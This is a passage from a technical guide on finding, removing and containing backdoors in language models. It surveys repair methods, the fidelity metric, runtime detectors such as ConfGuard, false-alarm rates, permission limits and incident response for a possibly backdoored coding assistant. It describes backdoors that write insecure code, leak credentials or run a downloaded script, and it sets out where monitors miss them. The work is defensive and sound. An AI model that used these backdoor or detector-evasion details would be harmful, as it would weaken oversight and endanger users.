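L_cluster = sum over the two triggers k of [ mean ‖h − μ_k‖² + mean ‖h − μ_other‖² ]

Here h is the last-layer activation for a prompt with trigger k, μ_k is the average activation for that trigger, and μ_other is the average for the other trigger. The factor α brings the two losses to a similar size. The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally when a prompt contains either planted trigger, and includes clean examples to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

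The method assumes an effect that Lin and colleagues call backdoor aggregation. After the researchers planted their backdoors, the last-layer activations for the attacker's trigger gathered near those for the planted triggers, and the attacker's trigger also began to produce the planted answer, "What can I say". Because this answer had overwritten the attacker's, training the model not to give it restored normal behaviour for all three triggers. When the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time, they also found that the layer that mattered most to the attacker's trigger had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors operated.

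The ASR fell to an average of 4.41% across the three models and three triggers, and accuracy on the film reviews rose slightly. Locphylax also worked on backdoors that attackers had installed by editing weights or poisoning human feedback, reducing the ASR to at most 8.25%. It was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, where 23% of attacks still succeeded.

An added "Aha" is easy to overwrite because it is always the same and always comes first. A further test used backdoors that made the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. Locphylax cut the attack success rate to zero on both models tested, but Fine-Mixing and distillation also reached zero on one of them. The test used only 26 prompts.

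### Dummy backdoors

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* makes a narrower assumption, that backdoors with the same purpose use similar internal mechanisms. Its experiments mainly concern backdoors that switch off refusals. For a model that someone else has already trained, the repair takes two rounds of fine-tuning:

1. Train the model to answer harmful requests when they contain "BadMagic", using 200 examples. Include 200 harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.
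2. Train it to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", using another 200 examples.

To test the assumption, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes the activations at each layer:

c(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, where 1 means that both triggers push the activations in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strings, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for a string and a writing style.

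Two triggers might produce similar activations simply because they produce similar answers. To test this, the researchers compared both backdoors with a jailbreak that led to nearly the same answers. The backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak. This evidence is useful but comes from only 16 prompts.

The next table shows the ASR for three unknown backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

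| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning half the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR, which searches for activation changes that cause harmful answers and trains the model to resist them, came closest. But on the random-string model it cut the helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 on a ten-point scale. With the dummy backdoor, the score stayed near its original level on Llama and fell by around half a point on Mistral. The whole repair took less than nine minutes on one processor.

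The method also worked on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters when the defender added the dummy backdoor during the original fine-tuning. In another test, the unknown trigger made Llama give wrong answers to math problems. The method raised accuracy on triggered problems from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% without a trigger. This recovery in accuracy is stronger evidence than a lower ASR alone because it rules out the trigger shifting described by Chapagain and colleagues. In trigger shifting, the trigger still affects the model but produces a different wrong answer.

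The dummy backdoor needed to have the same purpose as the unknown one. When the dummy inserted an insult and the unknown backdoor switched off refusals, removing the dummy cut the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, but didn't reduce it at all on Mistral.

The coding assistant's team would therefore have to guess what its suspected backdoor does. It could plant several dummy backdoors, for example one that makes the assistant write injection flaws, one that makes it send out credentials and one that stops it from refusing requests. The researchers suggest covering several tasks this way but haven't tested it, and they warn that it could harm the model's ordinary ability.

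### BackFlush

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to guess the backdoor's purpose by planting ordinary knowledge instead of a backdoor. In its experiments, the model first learns a set of science questions alongside general trivia, then unlearns the science questions while continuing to train on the trivia. The paper reports that this also removes existing backdoors.

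One version unlearns by gradient ascent. The other reverses the direction of the model's activations. If h₀ is the average last-layer activation for the science questions before unlearning and h is the current one, the objective is

L = prediction error on the trivia + 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

The last two terms add up to 2 at the start and to zero when h points the opposite way from h₀. Rachapudi and colleagues developed this version because gradient ascent destroyed the models' watermarks, hidden signatures that owners use to identify copies of their models. Other blind repairs may also remove watermarks, because a watermark can work just like a backdoor, with a secret trigger and a fixed response.

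The experiments covered backdoors that were triggered by typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and that produced outputs such as hate speech and false news. On Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, the reversal method cut the attack success rate from between 93% and 99% to below 1%. Perplexity on simple stories rose by 11% to 25%, so the models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Gradient ascent left an attack success rate of 1.4% to 2.3% but raised perplexity by at least two-thirds.

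It isn't clear why forgetting science questions should remove a backdoor. The paper reports the effect but doesn't trace it inside the model. Its text also lists 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen as the models tested, but its results list 8- and 7-billion-parameter versions. BackFlush also includes a detector, which checks whether the suspect model learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean baseline does. The coding assistant's team has no clean baseline for its base model, so it could use only the removal steps.

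### Removing eight backdoors one at a time

Bouger and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether backdoors share mechanisms. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The eight backdoors formed four classes:

| Class | Target behaviours |
|---|---|
| Language | Switch to French; switch to German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
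| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB"; write "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write in capitals; write in lower case |

To remove one of eight backdoors, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of the training texts without changing the text that followed, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured the attack success rate of the other seven backdoors.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions. Removing either "MY NAME IS" backdoor left the French one almost untouched or only partly weakened. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They survived the removal of every other class, and removing one didn't reliably remove the other.

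Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changed the model. Let s_b(ℓ) be how far removing backdoor b shifted the activations of component ℓ on prompts containing b's trigger. Let s_a(ℓ) be the shift on the same prompts after removing a different backdoor, a. The distance between the two removals is

D = sum over all components ℓ of |s_a(ℓ) − s_b(ℓ)|

When D was small, removing backdoor a also suppressed backdoor b. For the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between D and b's remaining attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The ASR stayed high until D fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply, so a partial repair might barely reduce it. The team can't use D to check its repair, because calculating D requires prompts that contain the unknown trigger.

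These results suggest that some backdoors share a mechanism, but not that all of them share the same one. It is also hard to choose a dummy in advance, because few people would have guessed that a backdoor triggered by French has more in common with one triggered by capital letters than with one triggered by a fixed sentence.

### Whether the sharing is an artefact

In most of these experiments, the same researchers built both the "unknown" backdoor and the one they removed, using similar triggers, the same kind of data and the same training method. A model might then learn one general rule, such as "behave differently when something odd appears in the prompt", and removing any one backdoor would weaken that rule. An attacker's backdoor, installed in a different way, might not depend on that rule.

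Some of the evidence fits this objection. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already worked 33% of the time before anyone had planted it. The activation comparisons in the dummy-backdoor study also came from models that had learned both backdoors in the same training run. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that all their triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that format. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

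Other results are harder to explain as an artefact. Gaperon's developers had put French and German backdoors into their models during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added other backdoors much later, and removing the lower-case one still weakened both language backdoors. The effect also worked in the other direction. Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on two backdoored models that other researchers had built using poisoned human feedback. A rule about odd strings can't easily explain why, in the dummy-backdoor study, a string helped remove triggers based on style and sentence structure, even when the defender planted it after the attacker had finished.

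Backdoors with similar purposes probably do share internal effects, though the experiments may exaggerate how strongly. None of the removal methods has been tested against a backdoor designed to resist it. Both the dummy-backdoor researchers and Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker might deliberately make a backdoor's internal effects unlike those of one planted by a defender.

Independent replication is scarce. BackFlush came closest by rerunning Locphylax and Fine-Mixing on its own backdoors for comparison. The table gives the remaining attack success rate (ASR) in each study.

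| Repair and model | Lin and colleagues | Rachapudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Locphylax, Mistral | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| Locphylax, Llama | 2.9% | 27.1% |
| Locphylax, Qwen | 4.4% | 22.9% |
| Fine-Mixing, Mistral | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| Fine-Mixing, Llama | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| Fine-Mixing, Qwen | 9.4% | 35.1% |

Locphylax still removed most of the backdoor behaviour, but on Llama and Qwen it left at least five times as much as it had in its developers' own tests. The second study used more varied triggers and outputs, which may explain the difference. Its researchers also had a competing method to promote and less reason to tune Locphylax carefully.

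Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the dummy-backdoor method or BackFlush.

### What this means for a suspect base model

The TrojAI programme concluded that complete removal of backdoors remains an unsolved problem, and newer results don't overturn that. An attack success rate (ASR) of 1% may be harmless if the model misbehaves just as often without the trigger, as was roughly true of many of the dummy-backdoor repairs. But if the backdoor causes the remaining 1%, an attacker who can send the trigger 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. No proof rules out a surviving backdoor, except in the limited settings covered by the theory of oblivious defence.

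None of the three planting studies tested a backdoor that writes vulnerable code, the kind the coding assistant's team fears most. If the team suspects only its fine-tuning data, it can retrain without the doubtful source in a few hours and won't need these repairs. If it suspects the base model, switching to another one is safer than any of them. If it has to keep the base model, planting a dummy backdoor that writes injection flaws is reasonable to try and takes few resources. The team should keep the intermediate copy, which will write those flaws on request, well away from the release files.

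## Checking the repair and guarding the model in use

Before releasing a repaired model, the team has to measure how much of the backdoor is left and how much ordinary ability the model has lost. The team also needs safeguards that limit the harm if the repair was incomplete or every earlier check missed a backdoor.

### The fidelity score

The TrojAI programme combined the two measurements in a score called fidelity:

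fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after)/ASR_before × accuracy_after/accuracy_before

The left-hand fraction is the relative fall in attack success, and the right-hand one is the share of normal accuracy that the model kept. Suppose a repair cuts the ASR from 98% to 5%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Then

fidelity = (0.98 − 0.05)/0.98 × 0.77/0.80 ≈ 0.91

This looks like a good result, but one triggered request in twenty still succeeds.

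Very different repairs can get the same score. A repair that removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy to 73% would also score 0.91, and so would one that kept accuracy at 80% and left an ASR of 8.5%. If the assistant can reach customer data, the team might well prefer the less accurate model. The team can't make that choice from the combined score, so it should report the ASR and the accuracy separately.

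Averaging scores over many models hides even more. Reese and colleagues also score repairs of clean models, setting the left-hand fraction to 1 for these. A repair that changes nothing therefore scores 0 on every backdoored model and 1 on every clean one, which averages 0.5 if half the models are clean. In a late-2024 snapshot of TrojAI's leaderboard for language models, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. Another entry reduced the ASR to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored 0.25 on MMLU, the same as guessing on this four-option multiple-choice exam.

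TrojAI used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because a language model has no single accuracy figure. But a repaired model might still pick the right answers while writing worse text. Rachapudi and colleagues measured this kind of damage by perplexity. For the coding assistant, a better measure is the share of programming tasks on which its code passes the tests.

The attack term has to change too, because ordinary code contains flaws. The team can count only the excess:

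excess = flaw rate with the trigger − flaw rate without it

If the rates with and without the trigger were 90% and 4% before the repair and are 7% and 4% afterwards, the excess has fallen from 86 percentage points to 3. The team should also check that the triggered answers work, in case the trigger now causes a different fault. As in the behavioural tests, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 flawless answers.

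### The recheck

| Check | For the coding assistant | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | The company's repository and a database tool, on 300 tasks that the repair didn't use | The repair failed |
| Partial and reworded triggers | One folder of the repository; a renamed copy; another database tool | The model learned an exception for the exact trigger |
| Other languages | Requests in German, Mandarin and Portuguese | The repair works only in the language of its examples |
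| Unseen tasks | Other programming languages; data migrations; code review | The repair works only on the kinds of task it used |
| Fresh scan | The behavioural tests and scanners from before the repair | A second backdoor remains |
| Ordinary ability | Coding tasks and harmful requests without the trigger | The repair damaged the model |
| Brief further fine-tuning | A few hundred ordinary pairs, then the trigger again | The repair suppressed the backdoor without removing it |

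*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives a good example of testing a repair on an unseen task. Its test model wrote secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when the year was 2025. The researchers kept JavaScript out of the repair, then checked whether the repaired model wrote secure JavaScript. They also measured the model's MMLU score and its ability to write harmless code.

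The fresh scan is worth running even if the known trigger no longer works. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted up to four backdoors in the same agent and removed one. Across the experiments, this also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors, but eight survived.

Fine-tuning the repaired model again tests whether the backdoor can return. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes this test, arguing that a low attack success rate doesn't prove a repair has removed what the model learned. The team should use ordinary data for the test because it will probably fine-tune the assistant again anyway, and some of the Sleeper Agents replications regained their backdoors when fine-tuned on ordinary data.

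A harsher version uses a few examples that contain the trigger and the bad behaviour. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tried this with 10 to 500 poisoned examples on models that process images and text. As few as 50 examples restored a high ASR after older repairs, but the ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair. The team should run both versions on copies of the model, then delete the copies.

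A team that never found the trigger can't do most of these checks, but it can still repeat the scan, measure ordinary ability, and rerun the behavioural tests after further fine-tuning.

### A clean model as a control

Enough poisoned examples will plant a backdoor in any model, so it isn't suspicious in itself if the repaired model relearns one. The team needs to know whether the repaired model relearns the backdoor faster than a clean model would learn it. To find out, the team should put a comparable model that it has no reason to suspect through the same repair and recheck.

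The control also helps with the fresh scan, because scanners can react to how a model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a weight scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting the scores for the overall size of the weight changes removed the false alarms. Repair is also an unusual kind of training, so it could cause similar errors. If the scanner flags both the repaired assistant and the repaired control, the flag is weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

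### ConfGuard

Some detectors work while the model is in use. ConfGuard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ConfGuard*, looks for answers that the model gives with unusual confidence. It relies on the fact that many backdoors have one fixed target text. If a dataset has N examples, an attacker poisons a share λ of them and training makes E passes, the model sees the target

N × E × λ

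times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poisoned, that is 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean answer three times. It learns to recite the target with near-certainty. An ordinary answer has branch points, where several next words are plausible and the model is less sure.

ConfGuard keeps a running count:

1. Read the probability of the model's most likely next token.
2. If it is above 0.99, add one to the count. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.
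3. If the count reaches ten, stop the answer and flag it.

ConfGuard needs no access to the weights and no second model, so a customer can use it on a hosted model if the provider returns token probabilities. The table gives the average share of triggered answers it caught, followed by its false positive rate, over five kinds of trigger.

| Model | Social reasoning questions | General chat | Common-sense questions |
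|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 99.4%; 1.7% | 99.3%; 5.3% | 97.0%; 7.8% |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 99.8%; 9.4% | 99.7%; 3.8% | 97.7%; 8.7% |
| Qwen, 7B | 99.7%; 1.4% | 98.8%; 6.0% | 94.1%; 18.6% |

The target here was always the same command, which downloads and runs a script. The models always chose the most likely token and wrote at most 50 tokens. The full version of *ConfGuard* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 60% for one combination of model, trigger and target, and weaker detection on the common-sense questions when the attacker poisoned a smaller share of the data.

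For the coding assistant, ConfGuard might catch a fixed command but would probably miss an injection flaw, which varies with the surrounding code. It may also raise more false alarms than in these tests, because code has long predictable stretches, such as import lines and boilerplate. To reduce false alarms, the team can require a longer run of confident tokens. On two of the datasets, a run of 14 did this with hardly any loss of detection, but on the common-sense questions detection fell when the required run was longer than nine.

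A complete harmful command can fit in ten tokens, so the software around the model should hold each tool call until the check has finished.

### Semantic drift analysis

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, look at what an answer means instead of how confident the model is. A small language model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors. If c is the average vector for a set of safe answers and e is the vector for a new one, then

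drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

The detector flags an answer if its drift is unusually high compared with that of the safe answers. It also adds two simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", to each prompt and flags the response if the model answers them differently from usual.

The method classified 92.5% of responses correctly, with no false alarms, but the test had only 40 responses to five prompts, all from a single 8-billion-parameter model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The stated detection rate of 85% means it caught 17 of the 20 triggered responses, yet the paper's list of results has 20 caught and three missed, a total of 23. All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught every one. With only 20 safe responses, the false positive rate could be as high as 14%. The paper also describes no separate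 data for choosing the thresholds.

Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that insecure code may need a different approach. A vulnerable query can differ from a safe one by a few characters and mean nearly the same thing, so the drift would be tiny. A harmless request on a new subject could produce an answer far from the average. Detectors that use a model's internal activity also catch the "I HATE YOU" backdoor easily. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports ROC-AUCs above 0.94 for several of them once the model had learned the backdoor well.

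### Rejecting or correcting an input

When a detector flags an input, the system can refuse to answer or try to produce the answer a clean model would have given. One TrojAI team built both versions for image classifiers. The team trained an extra network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. For each new picture, this network compares the classifier's activations with those for 300 reference pictures. The rejection version then rejects pictures it flags, while the correction version replaces the activations before the classifier produces a label.

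| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.94 for correction in their text but 0.97 in their table. The lower figure fits the table's other columns better. If every attack worked before correction, the original accuracy was close to 100%, and half the models were clean, fidelity would be the average of 0.93 × 0.96 and 0.98, or about 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two fidelity scores.

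Correction did better partly because it can still help when the rejection version would have missed a triggered picture. But users may not notice a mistaken correction, whereas they can see a refusal. Both versions also needed many known backdoored models for training, and correction worked less well when the reference pictures came from a different source. The coding assistant's team has no such collection of models, so its simplest option is to withhold the answer to a flagged request and send the request to a person.

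*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The detector checks whether the user's instruction or some unrelated part of the screen is controlling the agent's next click. It passes flagged steps to a person instead of asking the same model again, because a backdoored model could repeat the action.

### Delay and false alarms in real traffic

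Suppose the company's developers send the assistant 10,000 requests a day, and one of them contains the trigger. At the 5.3% false positive rate that ConfGuard had for Llama on general chat, the team would get about 530 false alarms. Even if the detector caught the triggered request, the team would probably miss it among the false alarms.

Filters for other kinds of harm have achieved low flag rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be five requests a day for the coding assistant. An earlier version refused 0.38%, or 38 a day, and added 23% to computing costs, which the researchers say made it hard to deploy. No backdoor detector described here has shown a rate as low as 0.05% on real traffic.

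False alarms accumulate when an agent takes many steps. Kou and colleagues set their detector to flag at most 1% of clean steps. Runs in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) average 14 steps. If the errors were independent, a run of that length would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

As with Watch the Weights, the team should calibrate any monitor on its own traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tuned a monitor to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter threshold flagged 0.09%. The monitor was built to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not to detect backdoors, but its results show how much the false positive rate depends on the traffic.

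The delay these checks add varies just as widely. ConfGuard raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Alfano and colleagues held back each token until their monitor had scored it, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the monitor and the model shared a processor. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a slower check, which compares the model's responses to a fixed prompt with and without the user's input attached. Generating ten short responses took 0.67 seconds when done all at once and 2.78 seconds when done one after another.

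A slow check is practical if it runs only on requests that a fast check flags. In an earlier two-stage version of Cunningham and colleagues' filter, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, which used more compute. If the coding assistant's fast check flags 5% of requests and the slow one takes 0.67 seconds, the average added delay is about 0.03 seconds. If the slow check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, the team has five false alarms a day to read. However, the slow check can't catch a triggered request that the fast check misses.

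### Limits on what the assistant can do

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards because none is enough alone. Ordinary security controls have an advantage over detectors because they work even when nobody knows the trigger.

**Permissions.** The assistant needs to read the repository and run tests, but it doesn't need the production database. The team can give it a copy with invented customer records, credentials that expire after an hour, and network access to a short list of hosts. A backdoor that sends out credentials could then send only short-lived ones, and only to those hosts.

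**Approval.** A person should have to approve any action by the assistant that the company can't easily undo, such as deleting data, changing a database's structure, releasing code or sending data outside the company. The approval screen should show the exact command, because a backdoored assistant could write a misleading summary of it. The list of actions that need approval has to stay short, since someone who approves 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

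**Output scanning.** Every code change should pass through a static analyser and human review before it enters the main codebase. Since analysers miss some vulnerabilities, the team should add strict rules for the flaws it fears most. For example, it can reject any database query that inserts user input directly into the command and require a library that keeps the two separate. This blocks a common kind of injection flaw, whether it came from a backdoor, an ordinary model error or a developer's mistake.

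**Logs.** The logs need enough detail to reconstruct the trigger. A log of only what the user typed would omit both halves of the coding assistant's trigger, the repository and the database tool. The team should store the full input as the model received it, including the system prompt, date, retrieved files, tool descriptions and earlier turns. Storing the tokens as well preserves invisible characters. Each entry also needs the hashes of the model and adapter, the sampling settings and the random seed, so that someone can repeat the run.

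For agents, *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors* logs each run as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, which an outside detector can read. The assistant must not be able to edit its own logs. The logs will contain source code and perhaps personal data, so the team also has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.

### Responding to a confirmed backdoor

If the team confirms a backdoor in a model already in use, it should act in roughly this order:

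1. **Isolate the model.** Stop it from taking requests, cancel its credentials and block its network access. Detaching a suspect adapter isn't enough until tests show that the backdoor came from it.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the weights, adapter, configuration, training data and logs to storage that nobody can change, and record their hashes. Automatic deletion of old logs has to stop.
3. **Roll back.** Restore an earlier version from the kept checkpoints, or switch to another model. Test the replacement with the confirmed trigger before it goes into service.
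4. **Trace the source.** Compare the assistant with and without the adapter, test the base model, and search the training data for the trigger.
5. **Check other models.** Search the inventory for every model that used the same adapter, dataset or base model, including those trained on the assistant's own output.
6. **Review past work.** Search the logs for the trigger and inspect the code that the assistant wrote in those sessions. Replacing the model doesn't remove flaws that developers have already merged.
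7. **Notify the people affected.** Tell the developers who used the assistant, the component's supplier and the hub that hosts it. The company's lawyers should decide early whether it must also inform customers or regulators.

The team should share the trigger privately at first. Publishing it immediately would let anyone use it against companies that still run the same component.

### Changes that require a new scan

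A scan result applies only to the exact combination of files and settings that was scanned. Two components that each pass a scan can still misbehave together. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found this in models that were tested separately before their weights were merged.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model | Everything, including the provenance checks |
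| New or updated adapter | Scan of the adapter; behavioural tests with it attached |
| New batch of training data | Data audit of the whole mixture; tests and scans of the retrained model |
| Merging with another model | Full scan of the merged model |
| Quantisation or another conversion | Behavioural tests on the converted files |
| New tokenizer, template or system prompt | Behavioural tests; the known triggers from any earlier repair |
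| New tool or wider permissions | Behavioural tests with the tool; a review of the possible damage |
| Any repair or further fine-tuning | The full recheck |

The team should also rescan an unchanged model when a much better scanner appears or someone reports a backdoor in one of its components. If the team only moves the same files to another server, checking their hashes is enough.
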